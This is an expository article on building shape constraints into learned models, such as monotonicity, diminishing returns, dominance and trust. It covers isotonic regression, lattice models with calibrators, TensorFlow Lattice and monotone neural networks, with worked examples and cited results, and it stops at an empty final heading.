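# Monotonicity and Other Shape Constraints as Guarantees Built into Learned Models

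## What is a shape constraint, and what counts as guaranteeing it?

A shape constraint is a requirement on the form of a function learned from data, such as that it rise with one input or have a single peak. The builder knows the requirement before seeing any data and wants it to hold at every possible input. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, give the example of a model that estimates the value of used cars. If two cars differ only in how far they have been driven, the estimate should never be higher for the one with more kilometres. Yet a model fitted to a few noisy sales can break that rule, for example by bending upwards to fit one high-mileage car that happened to sell for an unusually high price.

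A larger dataset does not reliably fix this. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a small neural network on 19,064 records of law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from just two inputs, undergraduate grade average and score on the law-school admission test. At a test score of 15 (on the dataset's scale), the network rated a student with a 2.7 average above one with a 3.5. Most combinations of grade and score were common in the data, but some were rare, and the network had few examples to constrain its predictions there. With more inputs, the problem can be much worse. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, searched for violations in the best ordinary networks they could train on four standard datasets. For up to half of the cars in a fuel-economy dataset,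 the network ranked the car and some variant of it in the wrong order. The highest figure across the four datasets was 98%.

### Order, monotone, partially monotone

A feature is one recorded input, such as a car's age. The learned function f turns a list of features into an output, and training adjusts the numbers inside f, called its parameters, until the outputs fit the data. If the output decreases as a feature such as kilometres driven grows, putting a minus sign on that feature makes the relationship increasing, so it is enough to treat the increasing case. "Increasing" here allows flat stretches.

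With a single feature, any two inputs can be ordered. With several features, the order is only partial. We write x ≤ x′ if x is no higher than x′ on any feature, and some pairs are incomparable. For example, if one car is newer than another but has covered more kilometres, it is better on one feature and worse on the other, so neither car ranks above the other. A function f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, which places no requirement on how f orders incomparable pairs.

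Usually only some features carry a rule; nobody knows in advance which way the colour of a car should move its price. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore split the input into a part a, which has a rule, and the remainder b, which has none. The function is partially monotone if

f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) whenever a ≤ a′, for every b,

with all inputs coming from a stated box, meaning a lowest and a highest value for each feature. The same b stands on both sides, which is "all else equal" in symbols.

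A single violation shows that a function is not monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues call this a counterexample pair, meaning two inputs that differ in one monotone feature and whose outputs are in the wrong order. If no such pair exists for any single feature, the function is monotone in all of them jointly, because a rise in three features can be made one feature at a time. But this requires that single-feature rises never move the output the wrong way anywhere in the box, and people tend to check only near one case. Liu and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal reoffending. Starting from one person's record, their network's output moved in the right direction when they varied each of its four monotone features alone, but in the wrong direction under a joint change. The usual check, plotting the output against one feature at a time from that record,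 would have missed the violation.

### Isotonic regression

Statisticians have used isotonic regression to fit monotone functions since the 1950s. It replaces the observed outputs with fitted values that never decrease as the input increases, while keeping the total squared change as small as possible.

Four cars differ only in kilometres driven. In order from the most driven to the least, they sold for 1, 3, 2 and 4 thousand, so the middle two are in the wrong order. Their fitted values a and b must satisfy a ≤ b while keeping (3 − a)² + (2 − b)² as small as possible. Without the constraint, the best choice would be a = 3 and b = 2. If a is below b, moving a towards 3 and b towards 2 lowers the error until the two meet, so the best permitted pair has a = b. The shared value that minimises the error is the average of 3 and 2, which makes the fit 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4. If that average had been below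 the first car's 1, the method would have pooled that car as well.

One way to price a car that isn't in the data is to give it the highest fitted value among the data points at or below it in the order. Gamarnik and Gaudio (2019) call this the "min" rule in *Sparse High-Dimensional Isotonic Regression*. The result is a step function that is monotone everywhere.

For one feature, the procedure takes time proportional to the number of data points, once they are sorted. For many features, Gupta and colleagues estimate that the time grows roughly as the fourth power of that number, which makes the procedure too slow for large datasets. This is now less of an obstacle, at least in theory, because *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of order relations among the points.

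The statistical objection still holds, because few pairs of points are comparable when there are many features. Two cars are comparable only if one of them is ahead on every feature. If the d features are independent, the chance of that for two random cars is 1 in 2^(d−1), which is one half for two features, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. Real features overlap, so comparable pairs are more common than these figures suggest. Partial monotonicity makes them rarer, since two cars must then agree exactly on every feature without a rule. If no points are comparable, the constraint has no effect and the best fit reproduces the data, including the noise. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) contains a milder version of this point, that under this order adding a feature can only improve the fit to the training data, which is a warning about overfitting.

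Han, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* that, when monotonicity is the only assumption, the worst-case squared error with n data points shrinks like n^(−2/3) for one feature and like n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 2 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about three times the data with one feature and about a thousand times the data with ten. Their lower bound covers every possible estimator, so no fitting procedure can improve on these rates, and monotonicity alone is too weak an assumption when there are many features.

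Using data from well-covered regions to predict in sparse ones requires a further assumption. Gamarnik and Gaudio assume that only a few features matter. Most of machine learning instead uses a model family with a fixed formula, such as neural networks, decision trees or lattice models (learned tables with interpolation between the entries), and monotonicity becomes a condition on that formula.

### Why chains of increasing steps are safe

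Those formulas are mostly chains of simple steps, each feeding the next, and one elementary fact makes them manageable. If g and f are both increasing, then so is f(g(x)):

1. If x ≤ x′, then g(x) ≤ g(x′), because g is increasing.
2. Then f(g(x)) ≤ f(g(x′)), because f is increasing.

The same holds if g produces a list of numbers or if the chain has fifty steps. The chain can also include decreasing steps. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that two decreasing steps make an increasing one, since the second reversal undoes the first.

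A single step that is neither increasing nor decreasing removes the guarantee. For example, an otherwise increasing chain might include the step |z − c|, where z runs from 0 to 10 and training sets c. If training ends at c = 0, the step is increasing on that range, and so is the whole model. If it ends at c = 3, the step falls from 3 to 0 and then rises to 7, and the model's output may also fall and then rise. The finished model can therefore still be monotone, but only by luck. Narayan and Zhao write in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* that having every layer monotone is "sufficient (but not necessary)" for the whole model to be monotone.

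Unconstrained features can pass through any step, provided the monotone features do not pass through it too. In f(a, h(b)), where f increases with a, h can be any function, because monotonicity in a only compares inputs with the same b. Narayan and Zhao sketch a film-revenue model built this way. The names of the director and lead actors go through ordinary network layers, while the budget goes only through increasing steps, so the prediction rises with budget whoever is in the film.

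### Four things people call enforcement

Writers in this field use "enforce" for procedures that differ widely in what they guarantee, and they classify these procedures differently. Gupta and colleagues listed restricting the function, processing it after training, penalising violations, and relabelling the training data before fitting. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) surveys penalties, architectures that exclude violations, verification after training, and repair driven by counterexamples. Someone relying on the model needs to know which property holds, at which inputs, and for which parameters.

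| What the builder does | What then holds | At which inputs | For which parameter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts the model family | No violations | All | Every setting that training can reach |
| Penalises violations in training | Fewer or smaller violations, usually | The sampled points | No setting for certain |
| Proves the property after training | No violations | All inputs in the stated box | The one setting under test |
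| Corrects the outputs | No violations after correction | All inputs in the stated box | Any setting of the underlying model |

Only the first row describes a property that holds **by construction**, meaning it is true for every parameter setting training can reach, so nobody needs to check the finished model. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) gives a recent example, in which the networks consist of learned one-dimensional curves. Such a curve is increasing if its coefficients are in increasing order. The network learns unrestricted numbers ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ and so on, and computes the coefficients from them. The first coefficient is ω₁, the second adds exp(ω₂) to the first, and the third adds exp(ω₃) to the second. With ω = (1, 0, −5), the coefficients are 1, 2 and about 2.007. Because an exponential is always positive, the coefficients are in increasing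 order whatever the values of ω. An earlier network of the same type was monotone only for some parameter values, so its training had to keep returning the parameters to those values. That also works, but the guarantee then depends on the training code as well as the formula.

Penalties are the easiest option and the weakest, and the four cars show one reason why. Suppose we add a penalty of λ(a − b)² to the squared error of the middle pair whenever a exceeds b, where λ is a weight the builder chooses. The best fit then leaves a gap a − b of 1/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 10 the two values are about 2.52 and 2.48, still in the wrong order, and no finite weight closes the gap. A penalty of λ(a − b) does close it here, once λ reaches 1. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks, where a plain squared penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so they had to build in a margin.

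The other weakness of penalties is that they apply only at sampled points. Sartor and colleagues note that these points usually come from the dataset, so the penalty's effect weakens farther from the data, which is where the law-school network went wrong. Drawing the points at random from the whole box, as Liu and colleagues do, is better, but it still leaves gaps between them.

A proof after training closes those gaps for one finished network. Sartor and colleagues nonetheless class this approach as "soft" monotonicity, together with penalties, and write that such methods do not guarantee the property. That is true of the training procedure, which may never produce a network that passes, but a network that has passed is as monotone on its box as one from a restricted family. Retraining the network invalidates the proof, and finding a proof can take a lot of computation. Wurm (2026), in *Security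 Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU, the common activation function max(0, z). One counterexample pair is enough to show that a network is not monotone, but no known method settles every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Building the property in replaces that search with what Wurm calls "a syntactic invariant", which a reader can confirm from the formula alone.

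Correction leaves the faulty model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. Suppose a network predicts prices of 1, 3, 2 and 4 for the four cars. An upper envelope replaces each price with the highest price at or below that point in the order, which gives 1, 3, 3, 4. A lower envelope uses the lowest price at or above that point, which gives 1, 2, 2, 4. Sivaraman and colleagues prove that the upper envelope is monotone for any underlying function, so retraining the network doesn't break the guarantee. But the corrector has to find the true maximum for each new input, and the network still violates the constraint when used without it.

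### The recorded inputs and the world

Even a perfect guarantee covers only the function from recorded inputs to an output, not the accuracy of those inputs. If a car-price model is constrained never to predict a higher price for higher mileage, a seller who winds back the odometer will raise the predicted price or leave it unchanged.

"All else equal" also limits the guarantee to comparisons in which every other input stays fixed. A car gets older as it is driven another 20,000 kilometres. If the model has no constraint on age, it may raise the price for age by more than it lowers it for distance, so the predicted price of the same car can be higher next year without violating the constraint on distance.

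Wang and Gupta show that a monotone model can still put group averages in the wrong order, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a model prices low-mileage sedans at 10 thousand and high-mileage ones at 8 thousand, and low-mileage vans at 30 thousand and high-mileage ones at 27 thousand. Within each type, higher mileage lowers the price. But if 90% of high-mileage vehicles are vans and 90% of low-mileage vehicles are sedans, the high-mileage group averages 25.1 thousand and the low-mileage group 12 thousand. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on such reversals for models whose outputs are never negative. The average that should be lower can be at most C times the other. To find C, divide each type's share of the group that should average lower by its share of the other group, and take the largest result. Here C is 9, from the vans, while the actual ratio of the averages is about 2.1.

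## How does a lattice model guarantee monotonicity and other shapes?

A lattice model stores its outputs for a grid of inputs and interpolates between them for every other input, as people once did with printed tables of sines. Whether the model is monotone depends only on the order of neighbouring entries in the table, so a builder can guarantee monotonicity by comparing those entries.

### Interpolating between table entries

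Suppose a lattice prices used cars from two features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The feature x is 0 for the oldest car and 1 for the newest, and y is 0 for the most driven car and 1 for the least driven. The output is the car's price as a fraction of its price when new. With two grid values per feature, the table has four entries:

| | Most driven (y = 0) | Least driven (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
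| Oldest (x = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Newest (x = 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Between these corners, the price is a weighted average of the four entries:

f(x, y) = 0.1(1 − x)(1 − y) + 0.4x(1 − y) + 0.3(1 − x)y + 0.9xy

The weights always sum to 1, and an entry's weight grows as the car gets closer to that entry's corner. At the centre, where x = y = 0.5, each entry has a weight of 0.25, so the price is 1.7/4 = 0.425. At a corner, the price is that corner's entry.

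A finer grid divides the square into cells, and the model interpolates from the corners of the cell that contains the input. Neighbouring cells share the entries along their common edge, so the surface has no jumps.

Engineers have long used such tables to correct printer colours. They would first fit another model and then fill the table with its values at the grid points, which ignored the error that interpolation adds. Gupta and colleagues built on lattice regression, which Garcia and Gupta proposed in 2009. This method chooses the table entries so that the interpolated outputs fit the training data as closely as possible.

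### Why comparing neighbours is enough

If y stays fixed, the price changes with x along a straight line, whose slope is

(0.4 − 0.1)(1 − y) + (0.9 − 0.3)y = 0.3 + 0.3y.

If x stays fixed, the slope in y is

(0.3 − 0.1)(1 − x) + (0.9 − 0.4)x = 0.2 + 0.3x.

Each slope is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring corners. The weights are never negative, so if both differences are at least zero, the slope is too. Four comparisons (0.1 ≤ 0.4, 0.3 ≤ 0.9, 0.1 ≤ 0.3 and 0.4 ≤ 0.9) are therefore enough to show that the output never decreases anywhere in the square as either input increases.

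The comparisons are also necessary. The model returns the entry itself at each corner, so if two neighbouring entries are in the wrong order, the model violates monotonicity between those corners. Gupta and colleagues prove that the comparisons are both necessary and sufficient for any number of features. For a partially monotone model, the builder compares entries only along the features that must be monotone.

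The exclusive-or table fails this test. Its entries are 0 where both features are low or both are high, and 1 where only one is high, so two of the four comparisons fail, one for each feature. The slope in x is 1 − 2y, which is positive when y is below one half and negative above it. A newer car would cost more than an older one if both had been driven a lot, and less if both had barely been driven.

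The comparisons are necessary as well as sufficient for monotonicity, so they exclude no monotone function that the table could represent. Constraints on other forms of the same function can be too strict. For example, the car price multiplies out to 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.2y + 0.3xy, and a builder could guarantee monotonicity by forbidding negative coefficients on x, y and xy. But that rule would also exclude x + y − xy, which is monotone on the square. Its table entries are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which pass all four comparisons.

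### Keeping the order during training

For any one car, the interpolation weights are known, so the predicted price is linear in the table entries. The usual losses, such as squared error, are then convex in the entries, so if no small change to a table lowers the loss, no other table has a lower loss. The comparisons are linear inequalities between pairs of entries, so adding them as constraints keeps the problem convex.

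On large datasets, training adjusts the table in many small steps, and a step can put two neighbours in the wrong order. The standard remedy is projection, which replaces the table with the nearest one that satisfies every inequality. For example, if a step lowers the bottom-right entry from 0.9 to 0.35, below its neighbour's 0.4, projection sets both to 0.375. Isotonic regression does the same when it pools two cars whose prices are in the wrong order.

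Gupta and colleagues found a full projection after every step too slow, so they used an approximation. It follows each step until the table reaches the limit of an inequality, then continues only in directions that don't cross that limit, so every intermediate table is monotone. They also tried LightTouch, which lets intermediate tables break the inequalities and makes one full projection at the end. A copy of the model saved before then might not be monotone.

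In both cases the guarantee depends on the training code as well as the formula, whereas in the networks of Krasnov and colleagues no parameter setting can violate monotonicity. A trained lattice is still easy to check, because a short program can compare every pair of adjacent values in its table.

### Calibrators

With two grid values per feature, the price changes at a constant rate along each feature while the other stays fixed, but real cars lose value faster at first. More grid values would let the rate vary, but they multiply the size of the table. Gupta and colleagues instead pass each feature through a calibrator, a learned one-dimensional function that rescales the feature before it enters the lattice.

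A calibrator for a numerical feature consists of straight segments joined at fixed input values, and training sets its output at each of those values. The calibrator is increasing if these outputs are in increasing order, which again requires only linear inequalities. An increasing calibrator followed by an increasing lattice gives an increasing model. In a task of matching business listings, the learned calibrator for distance was close to a logarithm, so an extra hundred metres mattered more between nearby addresses than between distant ones.

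Calibrators can also turn categories into numbers. Car colours have no natural order, but training can assign each colour a position between 0 and 1. It can also assign a position to missing values.

Calibrators can greatly reduce the number of parameters a lattice model needs. For a task with five features, a lattice without calibrators needed four grid values per feature, or 1,024 parameters in all. With calibrators, two grid values per feature were enough, and the model had 57 parameters and slightly higher accuracy.

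Learning the calibrators and the table together makes the problem non-convex, because the model multiplies the parameters of one by those of the other. Suppose a lattice with one feature has the entries 0 and t, and the calibrator maps a particular car to c. The predicted price is t × c. If the car sold for 0.25, the settings t = 1, c = 0.25 and t = 0.25, c = 1 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at t = c = 0.625, the prediction is about 0.39. The loss is therefore zero at both settings but positive between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

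Training can therefore produce different models depending on where it starts and how large its steps are. Gupta and colleagues sometimes saw accuracy change substantially with the initial step size. Monotonicity still holds, because the calibrators and the table satisfy their inequalities wherever training ends.

### The first case studies

Earlier work on monotone models had used small datasets, mostly with a few thousand examples or fewer. Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Google, tested lattices on five of the company's own problems. They compared them with linear models and with random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees and carry no monotonicity guarantee. In three of the studies, the lattice had to be monotone and the measure was the share of correct classifications on new examples:

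| Task | Features (monotone) | Training examples | Linear model | Random forest | Monotone lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same business? | 9 (7) | 8,000 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Does an advert match a search query? | 5 (5) | 235,996 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Should a web page show a given element? | 16 (15) | 20,000 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The accuracies in the first and third rows are low partly because those datasets contained mostly difficult cases. The random forest's small lead on adverts was not statistically significant, but the lattice's lead on page elements was. That lattice had 65,536 entries, more than three for every training example, so the data alone could not have determined them all. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by preventing overfitting. On the business task, removing the constraints from the same lattice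 lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, which supports this explanation more directly.

A fourth study used no monotonicity constraints. It used 1.6 million training examples to combine the predictions of two existing systems that sorted users into seven categories. The lattice was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the first system alone, compared with 9.3 for a random forest and 8.5 for a linear model.

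The fifth study ranked videos on YouTube, using 400 million pairs in which a user had preferred one suggested video to another. The lattice had twelve features, all monotone, with three grid values each, which gave it 531,441 entries and about 4.25 million inequalities. On held-out click data, the lattice without constraints was about half a percentage point more accurate at ordering the pairs, but in live tests the constrained lattice did better on measures of user engagement.

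Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way they collected the data. People can only click on videos that the existing system ranked highly, but a new model has to rank all the candidates. Without constraints, training could distort the function where examples were rare to gain accuracy where they were common, and this raised the offline score because the test examples came from the same clicks. A builder who relied on that score would have chosen the worse model, but the paper gives no figures for the live tests, so we don't know how much worse.

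The YouTube study also suggests using constraints when the data conflict with what a model's builder wants. Users tend to click on familiar videos even if they want fresh ones in the long run, so the builder can require the score to rise with freshness. Wang and Gupta later used lattices to impose ethical rules in a similar way.

### Too many corners

A lattice with two grid values for each of D features has 2^D entries. Each feature has 2^(D−1) pairs of neighbouring entries, so making all the features monotone requires D × 2^(D−1) inequalities.

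| Features | Entries | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit for a single machine at around 20 features. The main obstacles are storing the table and training it, since the constraints made training at least ten times slower. Computing an output is less of a problem because a method called simplex interpolation needs only D + 1 of the 2^D corners, which it finds by sorting the feature values. With 20 features it took 750 nanoseconds, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the full weighted average. Accuracy was about the same, and the same inequalities guarantee monotonicity for both methods.

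One solution is to add up many small lattices, each using only a few features. Canini, Cotter and colleagues did this in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (2016). If every small lattice is monotone and none has a negative weight in the sum, the total is monotone as well. With five features per lattice, fifty lattices need only 1,600 entries in total.

However, features in separate lattices cannot interact, because their effects add up, so the choice of groups matters. The groups can be chosen at random or by an algorithm called Crystals, which first fits a small lattice to every pair of features and measures how much the slope in one depends on the other. In the car table, the slope in x is 0.3 for the most driven cars and 0.6 for the least driven. The squared difference is 0.09, and it would be zero if the two effects added up. Crystals tends to put pairs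 with large squared differences into the same lattice.

Canini and colleagues also prove that a sum of small lattices with shared calibrators equals one large lattice over all the features, so splitting the table only restricts the model to simpler functions. This restriction seems to have helped on Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An ensemble of 50 small monotone lattices classified 85.53% of new cases correctly, compared with 85.36% for a single monotone lattice, 85.21% for a random forest, and 84.96% for a single lattice without constraints.

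### Deep lattice networks

Small lattices can also feed into further layers. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) combines three kinds of layer: calibrators, groups of small lattices, and linear layers that output weighted sums of their inputs. Training the linear layers determines which mixtures of features enter each lattice, so the builder no longer has to choose the feature groups in advance.

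Seungil You and colleagues keep the whole network monotone by tracking which values depend on a monotone feature. A linear layer sums those values separately from the others and gives them no negative weights. If at least one input to a lattice depends on a monotone feature, the next layer must be increasing in that lattice's output. Every step on every path from a monotone feature to the final output is therefore increasing. After each training step, the program sets any negative weights on those values to zero and projects the calibrators and lattices back to an increasing order.

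These networks can approximate any partially monotone function on a box as closely as desired. The proof relies on a lattice with simplex interpolation being able to compute the minimum or maximum of its inputs. It outputs the minimum if its entries are all 0 except for a 1 where all inputs are high, and the maximum if they are all 1 except for a 0 where all inputs are low. An earlier theorem by Daniels and Velikova shows that minima and maxima of suitable weighted sums are enough to approximate any such function. The proof doesn't cover the networks used in the experiments, which interpolated with the full weighted average instead.

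Seungil You and colleagues compared their networks with Crystals ensembles and with min-max networks, an older type of monotone neural network. The table gives results on new examples, with the number of parameters in brackets. Higher is better except in the last row, which shows squared error.

| Task | Features (monotone) | Deep lattice network | Crystals ensemble | Min-max network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
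| User intent | 49 (19) | 72.48% (27,903) | 72.01% (15,840) | 72.02% (31,500) |
| Adult income | 90 (4) | 86.08% (40,549) | 85.87% (3,360) | 84.63% (57,330) |
| Usefulness of a result | 9 (9) | 65.26% (81,051) | 65.13% (9,920) | 63.65% (4,200) |
| Score from human raters | 10 (10) | 1.2096 (81,601) | 1.2109 (1,980) | 1.3447 (5,500) |

The deep networks performed best on every task, but their lead over Crystals was small. On the usefulness task, the lead was about ten of the 7,919 test examples. On the rater scores, the deep network had 41 times as many parameters, and its error was about 0.1% lower. The user-intent result is more interesting because the training data came from the United States and the test data from 20 other countries. All the models in the table were monotone, so the comparison doesn't measure how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

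### Other shapes as inequalities

Since the table entries are outputs, a builder can impose other shapes by requiring inequalities between different combinations of entries. In *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) worked out the inequalities for several shapes that involve two or more features. Training again uses projection, and it took 10–20% longer with the extra constraints.

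Diminishing returns need at least three grid values for a feature. If the entries along it are θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, the condition is

θ₁ − θ₀ ≥ θ₂ − θ₁ ≥ 0,

so the second rise is no larger than the first. With several features, this must hold for every combination of the others' grid values. Without the final "≥ 0", the function is only required to be concave, and reversing the first inequality makes it convex.

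A single valley requires θ₀ ≥ θ₁ ≤ θ₂, and a single peak requires θ₀ ≤ θ₁ ≥ θ₂. Gupta and colleagues suggested car prices as an example of a valley, since a car loses value with age until it becomes a classic. The builder doesn't need to know the age at which the price is lowest, because the lattice has its lowest point at the middle of the grid and an increasing calibrator learns which age to map there.

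Gupta, Louidor and colleagues tried a two-feature version on 464 days of climbing records from Mount Rainier. They required the predicted success rate to have a single turning point in humidity and month together, which lowered the test error from 0.030 to 0.027, each with a margin of error of about 0.002. But they chose this shape after looking at the data, so the result is weaker evidence that constraints based on prior knowledge help.

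**Dominance** means that one feature matters more than another. In its strict form, the slope in feature a is at least as large as the slope in feature b everywhere, and neither is negative. Let θ₁₀ be the entry where a is high and b is low, and name the other corners in the same way. For a monotone table with two grid values per feature, dominance requires

θ₁₀ ≥ (θ₀₀ + θ₁₁)/2 ≥ θ₀₁.

In the car table, with a as newness, the middle term is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. Newness does not dominate because θ₁₀ is only 0.4. Going from most to least driven adds 0.5 to the price among the newest cars, while going from oldest to newest adds only 0.3 among the most driven cars.

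Strict dominance is awkward to combine with calibrators, because a's calibrator must be at least as steep at its flattest point as b's is at its steepest. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues propose range dominance, which restricts the calibrators' shapes much less. It only requires that moving a across its whole range changes the output at least as much as moving b across its own.

**Trust** means that one feature matters more when another is high. For example, a restaurant's star rating is more informative when it comes from many reviews. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, introduced two constraints for this. If a is the rating and b the number of reviews, the first, called Edgeworth, requires

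θ₁₁ − θ₀₁ ≥ θ₁₀ − θ₀₀.

Suppose the four entries from the car table are instead the chances that someone clicks on a restaurant. A high rating adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 when there are many reviews and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 when there are few, so the condition holds.

Unlike monotonicity, the Edgeworth condition can fail after a later increasing step. Suppose an output calibrator maps 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The order stays the same, but a high rating now adds less with many reviews (0.4) than with few (0.6). The second trust constraint, trapezoid, requires that more reviews never raise the output at the lowest rating (θ₀₁ ≤ θ₀₀) and never lower it at the highest (θ₁₁ ≥ θ₁₀). These conditions depend only on the order of the outputs, so later increasing steps preserve them.

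The same caution applies to diminishing returns. An increasing, concave calibrator guarantees them if the rest of the model is linear in the calibrated feature, as a lattice with two grid values is. TensorFlow's tutorial *Shape Constraints with Tensorflow Lattice* treats such a calibrator as sufficient, but its model has three grid values for the number of reviews and an output calibrator after the lattice, and either can cancel the concavity.

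The evidence that these additional shapes improve accuracy is modest. In one experiment, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues predicted how often people had installed apps from Google's Play Store, training on the "Family" category and testing on all the others. Monotonicity alone hardly changed the test error (1.276, compared with 1.279 without constraints), while adding range dominance reduced it to 1.250. They tried several dominance pairs and reported the best, which may exaggerate the gain. When the training and test apps came from the same mix of categories, the constraints made no measurable difference.

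A larger test used 19 features, again with training data from the United States and test data from other countries. Monotonicity alone gave an error of 0.752. Adding Edgeworth and dominance constraints gave 0.750, while adding trapezoid constraints raised the error to 0.764. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues think trapezoid constraints restrict the calibrators too much. They recommend Edgeworth as the most widely useful two-feature shape, despite its weakness in deeper models.

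### TensorFlow Lattice today

Google's open-source library TensorFlow Lattice implements calibrators, lattices and ensembles, and TensorFlow's overview lists monotonicity, convexity, single peaks or valleys, and trust among its constraints. Development of the library appears to have stopped. Safety CLI's *Tensorflow-lattice* page dates the latest release, version 2.1.1, to 30 July 2024, and Ecosyste.ms showed no code changes after that day as of its October 2025 check. The tutorial still ran in March 2026, but it needed Keras 2, an older version of the interface for building TensorFlow models.

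TensorFlow is now mainly in maintenance. Kuppala and Witcher (2026), in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, announced that work would be limited to security and bug fixes, updates for compatibility with other software, and critical fixes from outside contributors. They named ten companion projects covered by this commitment, but TensorFlow Lattice is not one of them. A separate version for PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow, has also seen little activity. RepositoryStats' *willbakst / pytorch-lattice* page lists 76 code changes since November 2023, none of them in the ten months before the count. Anyone starting a new project with lattices should therefore expect to maintain some of the code themselves.

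## How can a neural network be made monotone?

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs x by learned weights W, adds learned constants b, and applies a fixed one-dimensional function σ, called the activation, to each result:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The simplest way to make a network increasing is to use an increasing activation and allow no negative weights. Gupta and colleagues trace positive-weight networks back to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof that such networks are increasing. If x ≤ x′, then Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b because no weight is negative, and the activation preserves that order. Each layer is therefore increasing, so the whole network is too.

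The network in that paper learns unrestricted numbers and uses their squares as weights, so no training step can produce a negative weight. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) instead resets negative weights to zero, or to small random numbers, after each training step.

Features without a monotonicity constraint can have first-layer weights of either sign, but all later weights must be non-negative, because those layers mix constrained and unconstrained features.

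### The ReLU trap

Early monotone networks used S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which levels off at 0 and 1. Non-negative weights make such networks hard to train. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs that average 0.5 and weights that average 0.2. Its weighted sum is about 10, where the sigmoid's slope is only about 0.00005, so training barely changes the weights. In an ordinary network, positive and negative weights would largely cancel and keep the sum near zero. Sartor and colleagues add that a network with bounded activations has a bounded output, so it cannot continue a rising trend beyond the data.

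Most modern networks use ReLU, max(0, z), or something similar, partly because its slope is 1 for all positive z. But a ReLU network with non-negative weights is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The first layer starts from linear functions, which are convex. Weighted sums of convex functions are convex if no weight is negative, and applying ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function, so the outputs of every layer are convex too.

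Such a network cannot fit the square root of x between 0 and 1, although that function is increasing. Suppose a convex function f is never more than e away from √x. Then f(0) ≤ e and f(1) ≤ 1 + e. The point 1/4 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 1, so convexity gives

f(1/4) ≤ ¾ f(0) + ¼ f(1) ≤ ¼ + e.

But √(1/4) is ½, so f(1/4) must also be at least ½ − e. Both can hold only if e ≥ 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 already achieves that error, and adding layers, units or training examples cannot reduce it. Any relationship with diminishing returns has the same problem.

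*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks cannot approximate even the maximum of two inputs, which is both increasing and convex. Raising an input can switch ReLU units on but never off, so the slope in x cannot fall as y rises. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 must therefore add at least as much to the output at y = 1 as at y = 0. For max(x, y), it adds 1 at y = 0 and nothing at y = 1. If a network were always within e of the maximum, it would need 1 − 2e ≤ 2e, so its error must be at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square. In lattice terms, every such network necessarily satisfies the Edgeworth trust constraint for every pair of features.

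### When convexity is useful

Sometimes the builder wants a convex function, for example so that a downhill search for the input with the lowest output cannot get stuck at a higher one. Input-convex networks guarantee convexity by using ReLU and non-negative weights between hidden layers. They also feed the original inputs directly into later layers. The weights on these direct connections can have either sign, because a linear function is convex whether it rises or falls, so the output need not be monotone.

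These direct connections make the maximum easy to compute. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) uses the identity

max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v.

If u and v are linear functions of the input, the network can get −v from a direct connection with negative weights. Each further layer can include one more linear function in the maximum, so an input-convex network with one hidden unit per layer and m − 1 layers can represent the maximum of any m linear functions exactly. Such maxima can approximate any continuous convex function on a box.

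### Maxima and minima

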